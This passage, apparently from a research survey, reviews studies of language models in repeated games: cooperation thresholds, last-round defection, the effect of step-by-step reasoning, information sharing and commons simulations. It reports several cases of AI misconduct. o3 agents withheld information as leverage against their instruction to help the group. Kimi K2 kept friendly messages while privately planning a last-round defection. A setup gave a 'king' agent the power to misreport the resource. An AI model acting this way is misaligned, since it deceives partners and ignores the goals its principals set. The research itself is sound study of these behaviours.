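At least some models can respond to the value of the future when the prompt directs their attention to their own payoff. The evidence that others respond only to the mention of a future is strongest for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 cooperated fully even at a stated δ of zero. In tests by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to whether there was a future but not to δ. Nobody has published the obvious follow-up, which is to test that model at a δ of 0.1.

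### A design that would separate the explanations

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) reports an experiment on people that would adapt well to models. Subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew followed grim trigger. With payoffs of T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, the threshold for cooperation is δ = 0.5. Because subjects knew the computer's strategy, their single best plan was to cooperate in every round when δ was above the threshold and to defect in every round when it was below. Distrust of the partner therefore cannot explain defection at a high δ, and kindness is an unlikely reason to cooperate with a computer at a low one.

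First-round cooperation among the students rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. The rise was much steeper than in experiments where people play each other, which suggests that doubt about the partner normally hides part of the response to δ. Still, only 2% of the students followed the best plan in every round of every game, and about half cooperated at least once after their own defection had made the computer defect for good. A fair comparison would therefore measure how sharply a model's cooperation changes around the threshold, not whether it plays perfectly.

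A version for language models could separate the effect of mentioning a future from the effect of its likelihood by presenting the first decision in three ways. One prompt would describe a single round and nothing else. Another would describe a single round followed by a die roll that always ends the game. The rest would give a real chance of another round, with probability δ ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. The games should then continue at random with the stated probability, so that the agents' experience matches the prompt.

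Testing a model under three different sets of payoffs would be enough to show whether it responds to the threshold or only to whether another round is more likely than not.

| T, R, P, S | δ* | Best choice at δ = 0.4 | Best choice at δ = 0.6 | Best choice at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
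| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.67 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

A model that weighs the payoffs against δ would make the choices in the table. A model that responds only to whether the game is more likely than not to continue would defect at δ = 0.4 and cooperate at 0.6 and 0.8 in all three versions. If only the mention of a future matters, cooperation should jump when the die appears in the prompt and then stay level as δ rises. If training fixes a model's behaviour regardless of the horizon, its cooperation rate should hardly vary across conditions, though the rate would differ between models.

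The main measure should be the first move, since the partner has not yet done anything that could influence it. With 200 first moves for each combination of payoffs and δ, the standard error would be at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with up to 9 for the 32 one-round decisions per model in the Tsinghua study. Each combination should be run both with and without an instruction to maximize points, since Pal and colleagues never varied that instruction and δ together.

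A model that defects at every δ would need a further check. Kang proves that agents that only predict their partners' next moves and choose the best reply end up close to an equilibrium of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection at any δ, even if the agent could correctly calculate the value of later rounds. Asking the model in a separate conversation for the expected total payoff from each plan would show whether it can't do the calculation or doesn't act on it.

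Repeating the test with an unknown partner would then show how much cooperation falls because of doubt about the partner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most informative values of δ lie between the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.6.

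## What models do when they know which round is the last

Whether a player should cooperate at a given δ depends on what it expects its partner to do, so a single choice is rarely right or wrong in itself. In an announced last round, however, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, and there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded. A player that still cooperates either values something besides its own points or has not recognized that the game is ending.

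Earlier rounds are harder to interpret, because defecting in them depends on expecting the partner to defect later whatever happens. An agent therefore needs one step of reasoning to defect in the last round alone, but ten steps to carry backward induction through all ten rounds.

### "Ten rounds" and "at least ten rounds"

Pal and colleagues tested the effect of telling models when a game would end. Their five models played ten-round games against one another and against copies of themselves, with one game for each of the 15 pairings. The prompt said that the interaction "lasts 10 rounds" in half of the games and "lasts at least 10 rounds" in the other half. Each prompt also gave the current round number and the full record of play.

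When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated in every round, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all of its games. This earned GPT-5 32 points against each of the other models, which got 27. When it played a copy of itself, each got 28 points, two fewer than if both had cooperated in every round.

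Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models applies backward induction. That is true if backward induction means defecting from the start, but GPT-5's play was hard to improve on. Against a partner that retaliates, defecting in round nine as well as round ten would have earned it 30 points instead of 32. Defecting one round earlier would have raised its score only against its own copy, from 28 points to 30, because the copy was going to defect in round ten anyway.

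The 15 games provide less evidence than 15 independent tests would. No model defected before round ten, so each model saw the same last-round prompt in every game it played, and most of the models were set to give nearly the same answer whenever they saw the same prompt.

The one-shot control described earlier helps explain the four models that cooperated to the end. Llama had always cooperated in that control too, so its cooperation in round ten was not unusual for it. But Claude and GPT-4o had always defected in the control and Gemini usually had, so these three models can choose the selfish option when no rounds follow.

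Round ten adds a record of nine rounds of mutual cooperation. A model may treat that record as a reason to be loyal to the partner, or it may just continue the pattern in its prompt. It may also overlook the ending, since round ten isn't labeled as the last round and the model has to work that out by comparing two numbers. Adding the one-shot prompt's sentence about no further interaction to the round-ten prompt would test for this oversight. Replacing the partner with a stranger in the last round, while keeping the old record in the prompt, would help distinguish loyalty from pattern continuation.

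### Cooperation round by round

Felipe Affonso's comparison of 25 models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, includes cooperation rates for each round of its ten-round games. The prompts gave the total number of rounds and the current round number.

| Cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 71% | 56% | 57% |
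| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 69% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 69% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 67% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 66% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In the studies that Affonso cites, people's cooperation rate usually ends at 10% to 20%. Three of the Claude models finished far above that range, and both Gemini models and GPT-4.1 finished below it.

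Most of Opus 4.6's fall in cooperation came between rounds one and two, though the Claude curves are easy to misread as a slow loss towards the end. Its partners probably caused this early fall. All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against fixed programs. Of the 13 programs used in the prisoner's dilemma, three always open by defecting and another does so half the time. A model that starts by cooperating and then answers each defection with its own would therefore cooperate roughly a quarter less often in round two.

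The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the last round. Over whole games, Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If it reacted the same way in round ten, it would have cooperated 57% of the time if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. That is plausible, since its partners cooperated 72% of the time on average and some of the programs never cooperate again after a defection. Opus therefore more likely treated the last round like any other than abandoned nearly half of its cooperative partners.

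Comparing rounds nine and ten avoids most of this problem because the mix of partners hardly changes between them. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and none in round ten. The human range is a poor benchmark for either model because it comes from people playing one another, and their partners also become more likely to defect as the end approaches.

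The rates also pool games in which last-round behavior doesn't clearly show whether a model is cooperating or acting in its own interest. In the shared-resource game, everyone gets nothing if the players together take too much, so restraint can be selfish. The bar game has no dominant choice either, because going is better than staying home only if enough others stay away. Separate last-round figures for the four prisoner's dilemmas would be more informative than the pooled ones.

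### Why some models cooperate to the end

Affonso suggests that the Claude models that kept cooperating value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may just not be inclined to use backward induction in such decisions. But a model that cooperates after only 4.5% of its partner's defections does not value cooperation unconditionally. If it values anything here, it values returning a partner's cooperation, which many people describe as fairness.

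Inability probably doesn't explain why models this capable cooperate in the last round. It takes one step of reasoning to see that nobody can punish a defection there, and GPT-4.1, an older model, nearly always defected. But a model may not take a step it is capable of unless something in the prompt calls for it. Claude Sonnet 4 is an example. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, it defected in every one-shot trial but never in round ten.

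The result also can't be a fixed trait of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, had almost the same overall cooperation rate, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5's rate fell by 29 percentage points while Sonnet 4.6's did not change. Testing only overall cooperation would not have revealed this difference. The drop corresponds to 25 fewer cooperative choices in 87 games, though its exact size is uncertain because each pairing was run only once.

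### Defecting only at the end

Gemini 3 Pro appears to build a reputation for cooperation in order to exploit it in the last round. Affonso compares this pattern to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a calculating player imitates tit-for-tat so that its partner keeps cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, a player gets the highest possible score over ten rounds, 32 points, by cooperating nine times and then defecting. The model's moves fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation that requires no plan from the beginning. A model could cooperate in each round because its partner may retaliate in the next, then defect in round ten because there is no next round.

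The two accounts would make different predictions if the model expected its partner to defect in round ten as well. A model that plans ahead should then consider defecting in round nine, whereas one that checks only whether another round follows should not. Games against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat cannot test this difference, because those programs don't treat the last round differently from the others.

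In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), one agent began to move away from cooperation one round before the last. Two agents each chose an amount, and their joint profit was highest when both chose 3.75. The agent chose 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in the last round, which is the most profitable reply to a partner choosing 4.5. The paper describes concern for the partner as fading continuously as the end approaches. Two rounds are too few to establish a continuous decline, but a game with a range of choices can reveal a partial retreat that would be hidden if agents could only cooperate or defect.

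GPT-5 Nano defects from the start, so its cooperation rate can't drop in the last round. Affonso concludes that it treats each round as a separate decision, but a player who applied backward induction perfectly would also defect from the start. The number of rounds was known in every game, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Constant defection is a poor strategy against these partners. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, it earns 14 points, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32.

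### What the written reasoning can show

Word counts from the models' explanations do little to decide between these accounts, because they mostly reflect the choices the models made. In the final round, the Claude models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit, while the Gemini 3 models replaced their earlier talk of trust with words such as "strategic" and "defect". A model that is about to defect has reason to use that word whether it planned the defection for nine rounds or thought of it a moment earlier.

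A more useful measure would be whether the explanation mentions the ending. If Claude wrote that defection could no longer be punished and cooperated anyway, it could not have overlooked the ending. If it never mentioned that the game was over, there would be much less support for the claim that it values cooperation for itself. Affonso has released the explanations, so other researchers could count both cases.

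A model's written reasoning can also change before its moves do. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which both agents knew the length and could exchange short messages before each choice. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Its private reasoning had given more and more weight to self-interest as the game went on, while it kept its messages friendly and avoided any clear promise about the last round. The defection looks more like a plan than a last-minute realization. But this is a single episode chosen as an illustration, and it doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the defection.

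### Reacting to the kind of game but not to its end

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether open models respond to a known horizon in general or to the last round in particular. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without any strategy, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to players one level below. Teo proposes that a model picks up a level of reasoning from the type of game it recognises and keeps to it, without working anything out from round to round.

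Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member of the group. A contributor lost 0.6 on each token, but everyone earned 32 if all contributed fully and 20 if nobody contributed. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

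Teo tested the effect of the horizon by changing only the lines of the prompt about the game's length. One prompt set the game at ten rounds, and another set an 80% chance of a further round each time. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens in the open-ended game, depending on how randomly it sampled its answers. Theory predicts an increase, because the stated continuation probability (δ = 0.8) is above this game's cooperation threshold of (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5. Smaller models and models with only pretraining did not distinguish between the two prompts.

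Teo then added the sentence "This is the final round." The large model still contributed its usual amount at every sampling setting except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise because it did not recur. For each extra token the others were said to contribute, the same model gave about 0.5 to 0.7 more, much as people do. It therefore seems to have adjusted to its partners' contributions and to the kind of game, but not to which round it was playing.

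The prompts leave some doubt about this conclusion. The final-round prompt in Teo's appendix describes a ten-round game, lists two completed rounds, and then states that this is the final round. A model could reasonably ignore a statement that contradicts the rest of the prompt. In the ordinary games, the prompt did not give the round number after the first round, so a model could identify the tenth only by counting the rounds in the record. Repeating the test with nine rounds of history and a round number would take little effort.

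Teo suggests that last-round defection may appear only in models larger than these, which would reconcile the result with Affonso's. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 barely reacted to the last round, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 cooperated to the end in the games run by Pal and colleagues.

### A horizon that the models never saw

All of these tests depend on the models knowing when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper that got this wrong. Seven models played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and could talk before each choice. The earlier version described the games as lasting 7 to 15 rounds, with a maximum length the players knew. It therefore treated mutual defection, the result of backward induction, as the rational outcome and measured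 the models' cooperation as a departure from it.

Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round, so the models had no information about when the game would end. Cooperation can be rational in that position, so the benchmark did not apply, and the transcripts could not show whether the models could do backward induction.

The correction also removed apparent evidence of skilful endgame play. The earlier version credited Kimi K2 Thinking with "strategic defection timing". The model's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and it often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program that read the answers recorded these blanks as defections in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 rounds. In the original records, cooperation across all seven models declined to 76%. Once Pechon-Elkins and Chun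 excluded the blanks, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15.

Kimi K2 Thinking may still defect strategically when it knows which round is the last, as it did in the M3-BENCH episode, but the earlier paper's evidence for this came mostly from missing answers. This kind of error is especially misleading in a last-round test, because a model that reasons at greater length as the end approaches will run out of tokens more often in the final round, and the records will show a sudden defection that the model never chose. Checking for this requires the exact prompts and raw answers, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept and have now released.

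## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes models more cooperative

Defecting gains a player points in the current round and loses them only in later rounds. Reasoning step by step should therefore help a model work out why cooperating is better in the long run. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-V3.1 responded more strongly to the value of the future with its thinking mode on in donation games run by Zhu and colleagues. But other researchers have found reasoning models much less cooperative than ordinary ones. Whether that is a failure depends on the game, because a player trying to earn the most points should defect when there is only one round.

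### Games played once

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a pot, which doubles before the players share it equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of its 100 points, but everyone ends with 200 if all contribute.

GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop came with the first five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its answer and choose again had a similar effect.

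Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, running each game 100 times.

| Cooperation rate, without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

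Only the Claude row compares a model with itself, and Claude's cooperation hardly changed. The models in the other pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning. The GPT-4o test used the same model throughout, but the reasoning steps may have introduced a new goal. The prompt never told GPT-4o what to aim for, yet in one published example the last step it set itself was to "ensure self-interest".

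We can learn little about the shadow of the future from these results because the games had no later rounds, although the models were told that future interaction was "uncertain". Reasoning also isn't necessary for defection in such games, since Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models without it also defect.

### Groups that keep playing

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These numbers match a group's total gain compared with every agent keeping all its points, which can be at most 4,000. The o1 groups' low cooperation was a failure, because every agent would have earned more if all had contributed.

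It is less clear that short-sighted reasoning caused the failure. The models learned only after the first round that the game would repeat, so o1's first move was a one-shot decision. o1 contributed about 20% of the time in that round, so all-o1 groups had few contributions to reciprocate. In mixed groups, o1 contributed more as the rounds went on and GPT-4o contributed less. Groups with two of each model settled at a contribution rate below 50%. Telling the models before the first move that the game would repeat would show whether o1 could start cooperation as well as join it.

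In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either added one token to another member's payoff or removed three.

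| Model | Average contribution | Choices to give 5 tokens or fewer | Joined the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
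| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, contributed more as its effort increased. This result is tentative because the high-effort setting had only one run. The agents in that run earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, so punishment must have removed more tokens than contributions added.

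The shadow of the future was weak in this game. The prompts did not include a goal or the number of rounds to follow. The program also reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could respond to a particular partner's earlier choices. Agents could still respond to the others' average contribution.

Varying the multiplier gives better evidence that o1-mini was ignoring later rounds. If all seven agents are in the group without sanctions and each stops contributing for good once anyone else does, the cooperation threshold falls from 0.81 with a multiplier of 1.2 to 0.56 with 1.6 and 0.30 with 2.5. A player who looks ahead therefore has more reason to contribute as the multiplier rises, but o1-mini contributed 4.0, 5.4 and 1.4 tokens respectively. The results for 1.2 and 2.5 come from one run each.

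### The same model before and after reasoning

Comparing a model's choice before and after it reasons avoids differences in training between models. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) made this comparison in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs against five fixed programs, and the prompt gave a 70% chance of another round. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and measured how likely it was to make each move.

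| Partner | Best move | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 34% | 94% |
| Random | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until it is triggered, then defect | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's play against four of the five partners, but defecting more often against everyone would have produced much the same pattern. Reasoning also halved the probability of cooperating with tit-for-tat, the only partner with which cooperation is always worthwhile. Even after both players have defected, returning to steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns an expected 7 points at δ = 0.7, compared with about 3.3 for continued defection.

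Misjudging the partner explains much of this. In 95% of the cases where the model's reasoning ended by misidentifying a tit-for-tat partner, it had identified the partner correctly earlier. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly concluded that the partner always defects. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat partner looks the same as one that always defects. The model would have had to cooperate once to tell them apart. When it did recognize tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate.

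For the figures from before reasoning, a model trained to reason first was forced to answer immediately. A model without that training might play differently.

### A reminder about the total score

*SODE* gives a clearer example of ignoring the future, from the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B. The model assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. The arithmetic is correct for one round, but it treats p as fixed, even though the partner's later cooperation depends on what the model does now.

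The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. They kept the payoffs and the announced length of 30 rounds the same, and had already instructed the model to maximize its total score.

The effect is measured by strategy sensitivity, which is the cooperation rate with generous programs minus the rate with extortionate ones. A model that treats both kinds alike scores 0, and one that cooperates only with generous programs scores 1. Qwen's score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason at length, barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. A summary table in the paper compares Qwen's 0.80 with a baseline of 0.29, which makes the effect look larger because that baseline averages three models.

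A model can raise its score without cooperating more, by defecting more against extortionate programs. Qwen became more cooperative with generous programs and remained so throughout the game. With extortionate programs, its cooperation collapsed quickly whether or not it had the reminder. Its score of 0.80 means it cooperated at least 80% of the time with generous programs and at most 20% with extortionate ones.

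Cooperating more with generous programs served the goal of a high total. Against the more generous of the two, constant cooperation earns 3 points per round and constant defection about 2.2. But constant cooperation would also have earned more against the harsher extortionate program, about 1.9 points per round compared with 1 for constant defection, and Qwen still did not cooperate with this fixed program. The reminder may therefore have led Qwen to adopt a familiar rule such as tit-for-tat, without making it calculate the value of later rounds. Its reactions fit such a rule: with the reminder, it cooperated 91 percentage points less often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

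### When helping costs nothing

In all of these games, a model gains something in the current round by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models without that incentive. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could request and send information for free, and the sender kept its own copy. Only the agent that completed a task earned its revenue, but the prompt instructed every agent to maximize the whole system's revenue. An agent that withheld information gained nothing directly and worked against its instructions.

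Yadav and colleagues ran episodes of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, and the prompt always stated the number of rounds. The table shows tasks completed as a proportion of those completed by a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted promptly.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 41% | 68% |
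| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 6% | 4% |

Six of the eight models were further from the ideal in 30 rounds than in 10. A longer future therefore did not generally make agents more helpful, although longer episodes also gave them more messages to track. The results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 varied widely between runs.

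An agent can also fail because it is incompetent, so Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the ideal, which shows that it could request information and complete tasks. When the system made the requests and the model only had to answer them, o3 reached 15% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%.

The evidence that models deliberately withheld information is strongest for o3. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about holding information back or using it as leverage. Its output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, when each piece of information sent earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. Its performance fell from 50% of the ideal to 17% when the system made the requests, but its notes almost never mentioned withholding. The large number of automatic requests may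 have overwhelmed it.

### The horizon and the goal

These failures have different causes. Qwen tried to maximize its own score, as the prompt instructed, but considered only one round in its calculations. The o3 agents did think about later rounds, since information is useful as leverage only if they can trade it later. But they bargained for themselves, although they were told to help the whole group.

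Newer models can be more selective without being less cooperative overall. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The three models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Their overall cooperation rates were between 52% and 57%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5, two older models.

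De Melo and colleagues also tested a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The newer models always cooperated, while the older ones cooperated about 60% of the time. The older models may therefore have made some of their choices in the prisoner's dilemma because they understood the payoffs poorly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two generations also differ in training and size. The newer models also had to explain every choice, while the older ones mostly did not.

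In the last round against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Both had kept cooperating while their partners could still reciprocate, so the models probably differ in what goal they pursue when no later rounds remain, rather than in how far ahead they plan.

The evidence does not show that reasoning reliably makes a model look further ahead. Reasoning seems to make a model's choices follow its own calculation more closely, but that calculation may cover one round or many, and may serve the instructed goal or another. Reasoning can also reduce cooperation when the record contains many defections, as Liu and colleagues found in *The Memory Curse* when they compared agents with and without written reasoning. De Melo and colleagues call for a test that switches reasoning on and off within one model. Varying δ and the instructed goal in the same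 test would show whether reasoning extends the model's horizon or only makes it follow instructions more closely. In the first case, cooperation should depend more on δ with reasoning on, even when the goal stays the same. In the second, changing the goal should have a larger effect with reasoning on, while the response to δ should stay the same.

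## Shared resources: fisheries, pastures and other commons

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round offers the same payoffs, and earlier rounds matter only because players remember them. A common-pool resource, by contrast, is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that regrows unless its users together take too much. Today's catch changes how many fish there will be tomorrow, even if nobody remembers who caught what. Each user's choice therefore affects the future through the stock as well as through other users' reactions.

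Those reactions are also harder to direct at one player. In a two-player game, retaliation hurts only the partner who defected, but a fisher who responds to a greedy neighbour by catching more leaves fewer fish for everybody. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay popularized the term "tragedy of the commons" for this kind of overuse. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it when their members monitor one another and penalize overuse. Most simulations of commons with language models don't allow penalties, so the agents can prevent overuse only by restraining themselves and, sometimes, by talking to one another.

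### Five fishers and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
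2. The agents learn what each of them caught and discuss it in a group chat.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good.

The pasture scenario has shepherds grazing flocks on shared grass, and the pollution scenario has factory owners beside a shared river. The numbers are the same in all three scenarios. The prompt gives each agent the goal of earning as much as possible in the long run, over many months, but doesn't specify an end date.

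Because the fish double, the group can catch half the stock each month without shrinking it. That is 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 per fisher.

| Monthly catch per fisher | Stock at the start of months 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total per fisher in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tons | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 20 tons |
| 12 tons, while the fish last | 100, 80, 40, 0 | 32 tons |
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120 tons |

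An excess of only 2 tons each empties the lake in three months. All five fishers clearly do best by sticking to 10 tons.

A fisher who shares the lake has more to gain from overfishing than a sole owner does. Suppose that four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the group must catch 2 tons less than usual next month to refill the lake. If they share this cut equally, the fifth fisher gains 1 ton and loses 0.4, whereas a sole owner would lose the full 2. The prospect of a smaller stock is therefore not enough to prevent overfishing, and restraint depends on how the others would react.

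The greatest temptation is to take all the fish. If the other four fishers catch 10 tons each, the fifth can catch the remaining 60, which equals its share from six months of sustainable fishing. The others cannot reduce that gain by punishing the fifth later, because no fish are left to withhold. Equal, sustainable fishing can therefore be an equilibrium only if the fishers expect the game to last at least six months, which means a δ of at least 5/6 (about 0.83), compared with 0.5 for the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

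### How the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, for 15 runs per model.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |

The other models in the main comparison never lasted the year, and most of them exhausted the resource in the first month.

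When Piatti and colleagues then removed the group chat for the four models that had survived most often, overuse rose by a little over a fifth. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. But the first harvest comes before the first conversation, so talking could not help a group that emptied the lake in that harvest.

Talking was also the agents' only way to discipline an individual user. In another test, a fifth agent joined four copies of GPT-4o after three months, with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one published run, the newcomer caught a lot of fish in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

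The largest improvement came from asking "what if everyone did that?", which moral philosophers call universalization. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Average survival rose by four months and the average catch by 29 units. However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so they didn't have to calculate it and had a common limit to follow. Testing the question without the number would show how much of the effect comes from the moral idea.

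### The reproduction and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo again kept the fish stock from collapsing for 12 months, as did DeepSeek-V3, a newer model. GPT-4o underused the lake, however, catching only 71 tons per fisher out of a possible 120. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run. With the universalization sentence, it caught the full 120 tons per fisher, and the stock lasted 12 months instead of two with Llama 3 8B.

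Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed problem, in which housemates must spend effort removing rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. Five of the eight models that had always ruined the lake kept the house livable for 12 months in every run. They suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. The results could also be explained by a tendency to name large numbers, which would mean taking too many fish in the first test but removing more rubbish in the second.

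Newer models do better in at least one commons. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model shared a pool worth $120 for 12 rounds. Each copy could take up to $30 per round, and whatever remained then doubled, up to a limit of $120. The copies could not talk to each other. GPT-5, o3, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preserved the pool in all five runs.

However, this game is much milder than GovSim. A player earns one point for every $3 taken plus a quarter of the dollars left in the pool, so taking $3 more gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75, a net gain of only 0.25. GPT-4o mini's results show how much this matters, since it always ruined the lake in the reproduction.

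Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as the other three agents but chooses last, after seeing what they took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first tells the others the size of the pool, truthfully or not.

| Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
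| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
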